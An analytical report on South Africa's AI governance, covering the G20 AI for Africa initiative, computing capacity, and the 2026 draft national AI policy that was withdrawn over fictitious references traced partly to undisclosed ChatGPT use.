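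- The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a plan in February 2026 to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, as reported in Channel Africa's *AfDB, UNDP launch $10 bln AI initiative to drive inclusive digital growth*. This is a separate initiative.

The British money is the smallest of these sums and has the clearest link to AI for Africa. The larger figures are targets or frameworks, and adding them together would give a misleading total.

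By late 2026 the assistance facility had progressed further than the platform. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the facility among the UN's AI services as a tool for designing, adopting and monitoring policy. UNESCO's *AI in Africa* (2025) announced a plan to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff. There is little public evidence that G20 members have supplied computing power through AI for Africa.

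### The American presidency

The United States took the G20 chair on 1 December 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that this ended a run of four chairs from the developing world (Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa). A past chair normally helps its successor for a year, as part of a trio with the current and next hosts. The United States instead held its first planning meeting without South Africa, according to Asianet Newsable's *US hosts G20 Sherpa meet sans South Africa, signals new G20 era*. The guest list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 also omits South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

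AI stayed on the G20's agenda in 2026, but with a different purpose. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September and agreed a statement on innovation, in which they acknowledged the 2019 AI principles but did not mention Africa, AI for Africa or the UNESCO facility. They endorsed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, under which governments should apply existing sector rules where they can, write new ones only for problems those rules cannot handle, and consider the disadvantages of adopting a technology late.

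South Africa's reliance on older laws fits these principles, but its 2026 draft policy fits them less well because it proposes new AI bodies. The ministers also listed "unnecessary data localization mandates" among barriers to trade, whereas South Africa had argued for control over data throughout its G20 presidency.

It is unclear whether South Africa endorsed any of this. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that all 20 G20 nations had signed. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that members had kept to the topics under discussion instead of standing outside to make a point. But the G20 has 21 members, counting the African Union and the European Union, so 20 could have signed without South Africa.

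The African Union keeps its own G20 seat and could take up the AI work. Its deputy G20 negotiator, Sara Silva, has stressed the need for continuity into the 2026 cycle, the African Union reports. The UN, UNESCO's parent organisation, will have less opportunity in Miami because it was not invited, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*. Britain takes the chair in 2027, according to IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth*. It is the most likely of the coming chairs to revive the initiative because it has already paid for projects under the AI for Africa label.

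### South Africa's position in other forums

South African officials have made similar arguments elsewhere, saying that AI should serve development, that poorer countries need access to it, and that Africans should control their own data. After the summit, a deputy government spokesperson told TechCabal (*Africa at the centre*, 2025) that South Africa was happy to have put "AI and data sovereignty for Africa" at centre stage. Data sovereignty usually means that a country's own laws and institutions determine who may hold and use its data. Officials also mention safety in these statements, generally in a list with fairness, privacy and human rights.

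The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, has similar priorities. It asks member states to write national strategies, invest in skills, data and infrastructure, and reduce risks, but it does not bind them. South Africa's 2026 draft policy cited it as one of the frameworks the national policy should fit. The *Statement on AI for Africa Initiative* (2025) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that AI for Africa reinforces the strategy, but warns that national plans, African Union frameworks and the continent's trade rules could still conflict.

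In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the UN at the centre, respect for each state's right to regulate, and fair access to the technology. In a separate statement on the G20 task force, the South Centre (2025) observed that the task force's work "echoed" this text. Gungubele had told the Limpopo meeting he was pleased that BRICS communications ministers had adopted their own declaration without objections.

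South Africa also joined the consensus on the UN's Global Digital Compact in September 2024. In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess evidence but cannot make rules. For a country without a large AI industry, the panel is a cheap source of expertise from outside the companies that sell AI models.

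At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, South Africa signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. It was not a signatory of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. India, which hosted the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, made development and wider access to AI priorities, much as South Africa had at the G20.

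There is a good case for South Africa's emphasis. No South African company trains frontier models, so the government has little influence over how developers build them. The harms that have reached the country's courts came from careless use of ordinary chatbots. Models also work less well in many South African languages, and more data and computing power could help correct this. If only rich countries write the safety rules, they may write them to suit their own companies. T20 South Africa's think-tank paper *From digital dependence to digital sovereignty* urged the presidency to move Africa from using AI towards shaping it, and made the balance between innovation and safety one of its six pillars.

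However, South African banks, hospitals and power companies get the most capable models through the same cloud services as everyone else. An attacker does not need a local developer to use AI to break into a hospital's records. The Cape Town statement deals with deepfakes but not with cyberattacks, weapons or testing powerful models before release. The ministers who met in Chapel Hill, under a very different G20 presidency, did not propose such tests either, although TechRepublic reports that the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen raised the dangers exposed by rogue models at the meeting.

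The lack of a major domestic AI company does not seem a sufficient reason for it. Kenya has no frontier developer either, but joined the international network of AI safety institutes as a founding member in 2024. South Africa has started to build some expertise. With British and Canadian support, the University of Cape Town is setting up an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, which is meant to make tools for detecting risks in several African languages. The 2026 draft also proposed a national AI safety institute. Both would need processors to run the models they test, so safety work and access to AI depend partly on the same resource.

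### Public and private computing capacity

That resource is compute, the processors and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The main public provider is the Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, managed by the state's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR). Its supercomputer, Lengau, was the fastest in Africa when it opened in 2016, with a peak speed of about one petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations a second. It was built mainly for scientific simulation on conventional processors, whereas most AI work runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. By comparison, LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, has a measured speed of about 380 petaflops and nearly 12,000 GPUs.

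Private companies have invested far more.

| Company | Capacity in South Africa | Investment announced |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud data centres since 2019 | R5.4 billion by the end of 2027 (announced March 2025), after R20.4 billion in the three years before |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud data centres in Cape Town since 2020 | About R30 billion by 2029 (announced 2023) |
| Google | Cloud data centres in Johannesburg since January 2024 | Part of $1 billion for Africa over five years (announced 2021) |
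| Cassava Technologies | An "AI factory" with a planned 3,000 Nvidia GPUs | Up to $720 million across five African countries (announced 2025) |

The first three sums pay for general cloud services, including storage and office software, so they are a poor measure of AI capacity. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, instead gave its plans as a number of processors. Its AI factories are data centres full of GPUs that customers rent to train or run models. It planned to start with 3,000 GPUs in South Africa in mid-2025 and add 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over the following three to four years. The South African GPUs would be enough to adapt existing models to local languages or serve them to many users, but not to compete at the frontier, where single American clusters had passed 100,000 GPUs by 2025.

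Electricity limits how much computing capacity the country can add, though one such factory is a small load. A server with eight recent Nvidia GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, so 3,000 GPUs need roughly 4 megawatts, or perhaps 5 with cooling. A large South African coal station can produce several thousand megawatts. The difficulty is reliability, because Eskom, the state power company, imposed scheduled cuts on most days of 2023. The cuts became much rarer from 2024, but data centres still pay for generators and batteries. Teraco, a large data-centre operator, began building a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State to supply its sites over the national grid. Coal still dominates that grid, so growth without new clean power would raise emissions.

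Water is a more local problem. Cape Town came close to shutting off most of its taps in 2018, and parts of Johannesburg have had repeated water outages. Evaporative cooling consumes water but usually needs less electricity than closed systems that recirculate it, so an operator short of both has to choose which to use more of.

### Renting abroad or building at home

In October 2026 Finland offered to help South African researchers gain access to its LUMI supercomputer. *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported the offer alongside a warning from the CSIR about the country's lack of computing power for AI. There was still no agreement at the start of November, according to *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer* (Whitehead, 2026). With an agreement, a university team could submit a large training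 job over the internet and download the finished model. Research access would be less useful to a start-up that must serve customers around the clock, or to a hospital that cannot send patient records abroad.

Building something comparable would be expensive. LUMI's successor for AI will cost €387.8 million under a contract described in *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026). That is dozens of times the R98.5 million that South Africa's public platform for digital research received in 2025/26.

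Whether to rent or build depends largely on how heavily the GPUs would be used. Cassava's plan would cost about $48,000 per GPU if the full $720 million buys 15,000 of them. If renting a similar GPU costs $2.50 an hour, a year of constant use would cost about $22,000, and buying would pay for itself in a little over two years, excluding electricity and staff. At half that use it would take more than four years, by which time newer chips would have made the old ones poor value. A national facility therefore makes financial sense only if enough universities, companies and departments share it.

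Supporters of local capacity also have reasons that do not depend on current prices. Engineers learn by running large machines. A foreign provider can also raise its charges or lose its government's permission to serve a country, and South Africa's exclusion from the G20 has made the risk of losing access harder to dismiss. Local ownership would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers but not end it, since the GPUs would still come from American companies, as LUMI's chips do, and would fall under American export rules.

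The National Policy on Data and Cloud, gazetted on 31 May 2024, requires government data that bears on national security and sovereignty to stay on infrastructure inside South Africa. Other personal data may go abroad if the transfer meets the conditions in POPIA, the data protection law, for example where the recipient is subject to comparable protections. The policy also encourages data-centre investors to supply their own electricity and water. A 2021 draft treated all data generated in South Africa as the country's property, but the department dropped that provision.

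Requiring data to be stored in South Africa does not guarantee local control over it. A department could comply by using an American company's data centre in Johannesburg, but a 2018 US law lets American courts order that company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Stricter sovereignty would require a local operator, or encryption with keys the provider never holds.

In the 2026 draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies endorsed data sovereignty and promised supercomputing facilities for start-ups and small firms. It did not plan to design a funding approach or secure the money until 2026/27, the year after it expected to finalise the policy.

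## The national AI policy from the 2024 framework to the redraft

South Africa spent two years preparing the policy it withdrew in April 2026. In April 2024, the DCDT presented a discussion document on a national AI plan at a government summit on AI and set up an expert advisory council. It then wrote a policy framework, dated August 2024. Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework* gives 25 October as the publication date and 29 November as the deadline for comments, which left the public five weeks to respond.

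### The 2024 framework

The *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) is short. Its contents page lists nine pillars: talent, digital infrastructure, research, use of AI in the public sector, ethical guidelines, privacy, safety and security, transparency, and fairness. Most consist of an aim and a few brief proposals. Under safety and security, for example, the department proposed cybersecurity measures and "frameworks to identify and mitigate risks" but did not name any risks. The department expected the eventual policy to provide a basis for regulations and possibly an AI Act.

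The department used the "futures triangle", a planning method associated with the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah, to define the problem. Planners list the pressures of the present (the "push"), the future they hope for (the "pull") and the obstacles they have inherited (the "weight"), and then look for a future that is plausible given all three. The department's push included rapid technical progress, its pull included lower unemployment, and its weight included unequal access to the internet. The department concluded that the country had to adopt AI quickly but also invest in infrastructure, or poorer people would be left out.

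The method helps to organise a discussion but does not rank anything, so a minister could not use it to decide whether to pay for rural fibre or a new regulator first. The department reused the triangle almost unchanged in 2026, describing the push as "quantitative factors" without giving a figure for any of them.

The department received 32 submissions on the framework. It listed 28 in the references to the 2026 draft, including those from Eskom, Microsoft, Huawei, the Information Regulator and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Child Law, but did not summarise their arguments or say which it had accepted. The main criticisms on public record therefore come from outside the submissions process. *South Africa's AI dilemma*, published by the Institute for Security Studies, reports complaints that the framework was top-down, had no clear methodology and did not align with UNESCO's and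 the African Union's work on AI. The institute also faulted the department for never gazetting the framework and for giving no timeline for reviewing the comments.

### Pillars and timetable of the 2026 draft

In February 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described the draft as having five pillars and leaving AI to existing regulators. The version that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gazetted in April added a sixth pillar, on growth and jobs, and a new AI regulatory authority. The department divided the six pillars into 14 "building blocks".

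| Pillar | Building blocks | Example of a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and talent | Education and training; digital infrastructure | Teach AI from primary school to university |
| Inclusive growth and jobs | Research and innovation; start-ups and small firms | Let start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision |
| Responsible governance | Safety and security; privacy and data protection; professional responsibility | Write a code of conduct for AI professionals |
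| Ethical and inclusive AI | Ethical guidelines; fairness and bias | Require gender and human rights impact assessments |
| Culture and international integration | Cultural and human values; global collaboration | Translate between the 12 official languages in real time |
| Human-centred deployment | Human control; transparency and explainability; public-sector use | Build "safety brakes" into critical systems |

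The department planned to carry this out over three financial years. In 2025/26 it would finalise the policy and publish draft rules on unacceptable risks. In 2026/27 it would bring in rules for high-risk uses, publish draft rules for medium and low risks, and adopt strategies for individual sectors. Everything else would follow in 2027/28.

The government's financial year starts on 1 April, so the first year in the gazette's timetable had ended before the minister gazetted the draft on 10 April 2026. Officials knew this. ITWeb reported that one had told MPs earlier in the year that the department would finalise the policy in 2026/27. *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase* (Mawson, 2026) put the likely start of implementation in 2027/28. The timetable was probably left over from an earlier version, which suggests that nobody had checked the final text closely.

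### Seven new bodies

The department proposed to establish seven bodies:

- A National AI Commission, or Office, to coordinate policy and monitor progress.
- An AI Ethics Board to enforce ethical standards on bias, privacy and fairness.
- An AI Regulatory Authority to audit AI systems, monitor compliance and issue certificates.
- An AI Ombudsperson Office, where people could challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress.
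- An AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people and organisations harmed by AI, especially where liability is hard to determine.
- A National AI Safety Institute to advance research on AI safety and write guidelines with similar institutes abroad.
- An Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre to track and improve service delivery "in each sector of government and society".

The proposed bodies have overlapping duties. The authority would audit systems for fairness, the ethics board would enforce fairness, and a further "independent oversight body" would certify high-stakes systems, although the authority would also issue certificates. The department considered setting up the ethics board as a non-profit company, which could not enforce anything against other companies unless an Act gave it the power. The monitoring centre raises a privacy concern because, elsewhere in the draft, the department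 proposed combining data from many sources into "a complete security and activity view", with no stated limits on whose activity this would cover. This is hard to reconcile with another principle the department endorsed, that organisations should collect as little personal data as possible and use it only for a stated purpose.

The ombudsperson and the superfund would matter most to someone harmed by AI. Suppose a public hospital uses AI software to rank scans by urgency, and the software puts a patient with a tumour near the bottom of the list, so she starts treatment three months late. Under the draft, the hospital would have to tell her in plain language that an AI system had affected her care, and a named official would be accountable for the system.

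She could then go to the ombudsperson, who might help her even if a staff member had approved the ranking, in which case section 71 of POPIA may not apply. But the department did not specify whether the ombudsperson could order the hospital to act or only make recommendations. Correcting the ranking would also come too late for this patient, who needs compensation.

If she sues, the hospital may blame the software developer, and the developer may blame the hospital's old scanner. The superfund was meant for cases like this. The department wanted to model it on the Road Accident Fund, a state insurer that pays people injured on the roads in place of the driver who caused the accident. A fuel levy finances that fund, but claimants must still show that a driver was negligent. If the superfund kept this rule, the patient would have to prove that someone was at fault, which she cannot do. Dropping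 the rule would make it a no-fault scheme, unlike the Road Accident Fund.

The superfund's income is equally uncertain. Fuel use is a rough measure of how much people drive, but AI has no obvious equivalent, and the department did not say whether developers, users or taxpayers would pay. Even with a steady levy, the Road Accident Fund has built up large deficits and a long backlog of claims. The draft contains no cost estimate for the superfund or any of the other six bodies, and the department planned to begin designing and funding them only in the second year.

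### Risk levels and foundation models

The department took the idea of regulating AI by level of risk from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems. It requires disclosure for certain others, including chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. A company can work out where its product belongs because the Act defines which systems are high-risk. They are safety components of certain regulated products and, subject to some exceptions, systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams.

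South Africa's draft refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risks, but has no comparable test. The department's examples of high-risk systems and settings included water systems, energy grids, credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare, but not recruitment. A firm selling software that sorts job applications therefore could not tell from the draft whether its product was high-risk, or whether its duties would start at the same time as those for high-risk systems or later. The department also did not list the practices it considered unacceptable, although it wanted to regulate those first.

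It dealt only briefly with the most capable AI. The department wrote, under research and innovation rather than safety, that "highly capable AI foundation models" would need further policy. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The department recognised that some of them pose "unpredictable risks" and wanted different regulatory thresholds for them, but did not propose what the thresholds should measure. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Africa's public supercomputer, Lengau, would need over 300 years at peak speed to do that many, so a similar threshold would in practice apply to foreign developers. The department wanted foreign providers to meet local accountability standards, but it did not give the proposed safety institute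 power to examine their models before release.

### An open starting point

The department left several options open for how to regulate AI. It described four approaches (putting ethics first, regulating flexibly, concentrating on economic growth, and following global standards) and called a combination of all four ideal. Later passages marked "OPTION" include broad principles instead of detailed rules, legislation for some sectors, and licences for deploying high-risk AI. These options would affect companies very differently. For example, a bank that needed a licence to use a credit model would have to wait for a regulator, but if it had to follow a principle of fairness instead, it could start at once and defend the model later.

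The department had explained in an opening note that the draft was deliberately vague because AI was changing fast and the department wanted experts and industry to help define terms. It asked readers to treat the draft as "a point of departure". This is a fair defence of the options, since public comment is less useful to a department that has already made up its mind. But the 2024 framework had already served as the starting point, and two years later companies still had few definite rules to comment on. The defence also doesn't explain the outdated timetable or the draft's internal contradictions.

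Some of those contradictions are important. The department insisted that the policy should not prescribe specific technologies, but called for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. It presented this as a way to keep humans involved in critical decisions, although the rating happens during training and does not ensure that anyone oversees the model when, for example, a hospital uses it. It also stated that local personal data "must be treated as a public good", although the same passage begins by limiting this treatment to data that is not private.

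### The false references

The draft was withdrawn because of its references. On 24 April 2026 the organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems in the draft, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. At about the same time, News24 journalists checked the reference list. Their article, *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), reported that at least six of the 67 entries were invented, and printed five of them.

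The journalists found no sign that one of the cited journals, the *AI Policy Journal*, existed. The other four were real, but editors at the *South African Journal of Philosophy* and the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* confirmed that they had never published the articles attributed to them. The editor of *AI & Society* could not locate the article attributed to that journal, and the one attributed to the *Journal of African Law* was missing from the cited issue. Of the 67 entries, 28 were submissions on the framework and others were news articles or official reports, so the false entries made up a larger share of the academic sources than of the full list.

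The department first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the draft's substance. But Malatsi withdrew the draft on Sunday 26 April. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility.

The formal withdrawal took longer. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported Cabinet's decision on 5 June. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reported that the notice withdrawing the draft "in its entirety" appeared in a gazette dated 12 June. The public comment period had ended two days earlier, having formally run its full length even though the minister had already abandoned the policy.

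The department placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which is not a finding of guilt. At a parliamentary briefing on 26 May, the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the two had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. According to Moonstone, she traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the false entries came from it. It is doubtful that the document accounts for all of them, because four of the five titles News24 printed mention South Africa, an unlikely subject for a Chilean document's sources. An AI tool may instead have invented the entries while officials were adapting the text.

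MPs worried that the department was scapegoating the two officials, according to ITWeb. Malatsi conceded that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and that he had not verified each reference himself. Responsibility extended beyond the two officials, because the draft had passed through the department, the ministry and Cabinet. The African National Congress (ANC) demanded that Malatsi account to Parliament, ITWeb reported. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, the ANC's partner in the coalition government, but ANC ministers sat in the Cabinet that approved the draft.

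### References or substance

Malatsi told MPs in May that "a reasonable size of the substance" had not been widely contested before the references came to light, Mzekandaba reported. If the substance was sound, the department could replace the false entries and republish the draft fairly quickly. But Malatsi withdrew the draft 16 days into a comment period of about two months, when many organisations would still have been writing their submissions, so the lack of objections by then is weak evidence of what they thought of it.

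The footnotes partly support his view. None of the five false articles that News24 named appears in them, so no particular statement in the draft depends on those articles. However, the draft has only 24 footnotes, the last of which is on page 21 of 86, and most support definitions of AI and machine learning. One cites a paper on predicting Nepalese share prices for the claim that machine learning can help with decisions in healthcare, finance and digital markets. The detailed proposals for new regulators, the superfund and the risk levels come later and have no footnotes. Replacing six references would therefore leave the main proposals as poorly supported as before.

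Cabinet's stated reason for the withdrawal also went beyond the references, as it wanted a "rework" so that the policy would achieve its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. ASSAf (2026), the national science academy, called for more scientific rigour, transparency and expert oversight. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) asked whether the withdrawal might be an opportunity, while noting that Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia already had national AI policies. The case for rewriting the substance is stronger. The department could do this without starting again, keeping the ombudsperson and the staging of rules by risk if it worked out how they would operate.

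### The expert panel and the redraft

In May, Malatsi appointed a seven-member panel to advise on the new draft. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs it. The other members are:

- Vukosi Marivate, an AI researcher at the University of Pretoria
- Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town
- Heather Irvine, a technology lawyer at the firm Bowmans
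- Tshepo Feela, a member of the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, who heads cybersecurity research at the CSIR
- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate

The members are unpaid and had to declare conflicts of interest. Some MPs would have preferred a larger meeting with many interested groups, and asked how the minister had chosen the members. Malatsi replied that the department would consult other groups as well. When MPs asked whether the department itself had the expertise to lead on AI policy, he answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't", Moonstone reported.

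The panel can assess the withdrawn draft's policy positions and evidence, recommend what to revise or remove, and suggest real sources to replace the false ones. It also answers questions that the minister refers to it. Officials write the new policy, and the panel then gives a final opinion on whether the text reflects its recommendations. The minister may reject the panel's advice, and the department supplies a document setting out the government's priorities for the review. The public could judge the panel's influence on the policy only if the department published the panel's opinions alongside the draft.

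The timetable has already slipped. In May, officials planned to take the new draft to Cabinet in November and December 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, and Malatsi hoped to have a finished policy by March 2027. By September, he was promising only to put the draft before Cabinet by the end of the financial year (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). The drafting team was working to a deadline of 30 November (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The draft will not be published until Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). If Cabinet approves it in March 2027 and again allows sixty days for comment, the comment period alone will last until about June.

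### Parliament and an AI Act

The secrecy led to a dispute in November, when officials working on the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Departments often keep a text confidential until Cabinet has seen it, so that ministers can still change it freely. But this department had lost credibility because nobody checked its last draft properly, and it could have described its progress without releasing the text. The Constitution allows the committee to summon anyone to give evidence, so it could require the officials to appear.

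At the same meeting, the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported that the committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, had argued in July that good governance gives a country an advantage and need not hold back innovation. An Act could bind private companies, which a policy cannot, and could give an ombudsperson the power to make orders. The main argument for waiting is that the policy is supposed to settle what such an Act should contain. If MPs legislate first, they will have to decide themselves which systems are high-risk and who regulates them, which the department left open in April.

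A committee of the National Assembly can introduce a Bill without the department's permission, but only the finance minister may introduce one that imposes a tax or levy. The committee could therefore propose a regulator and an ombudsperson, but not a levy to pay for the superfund.
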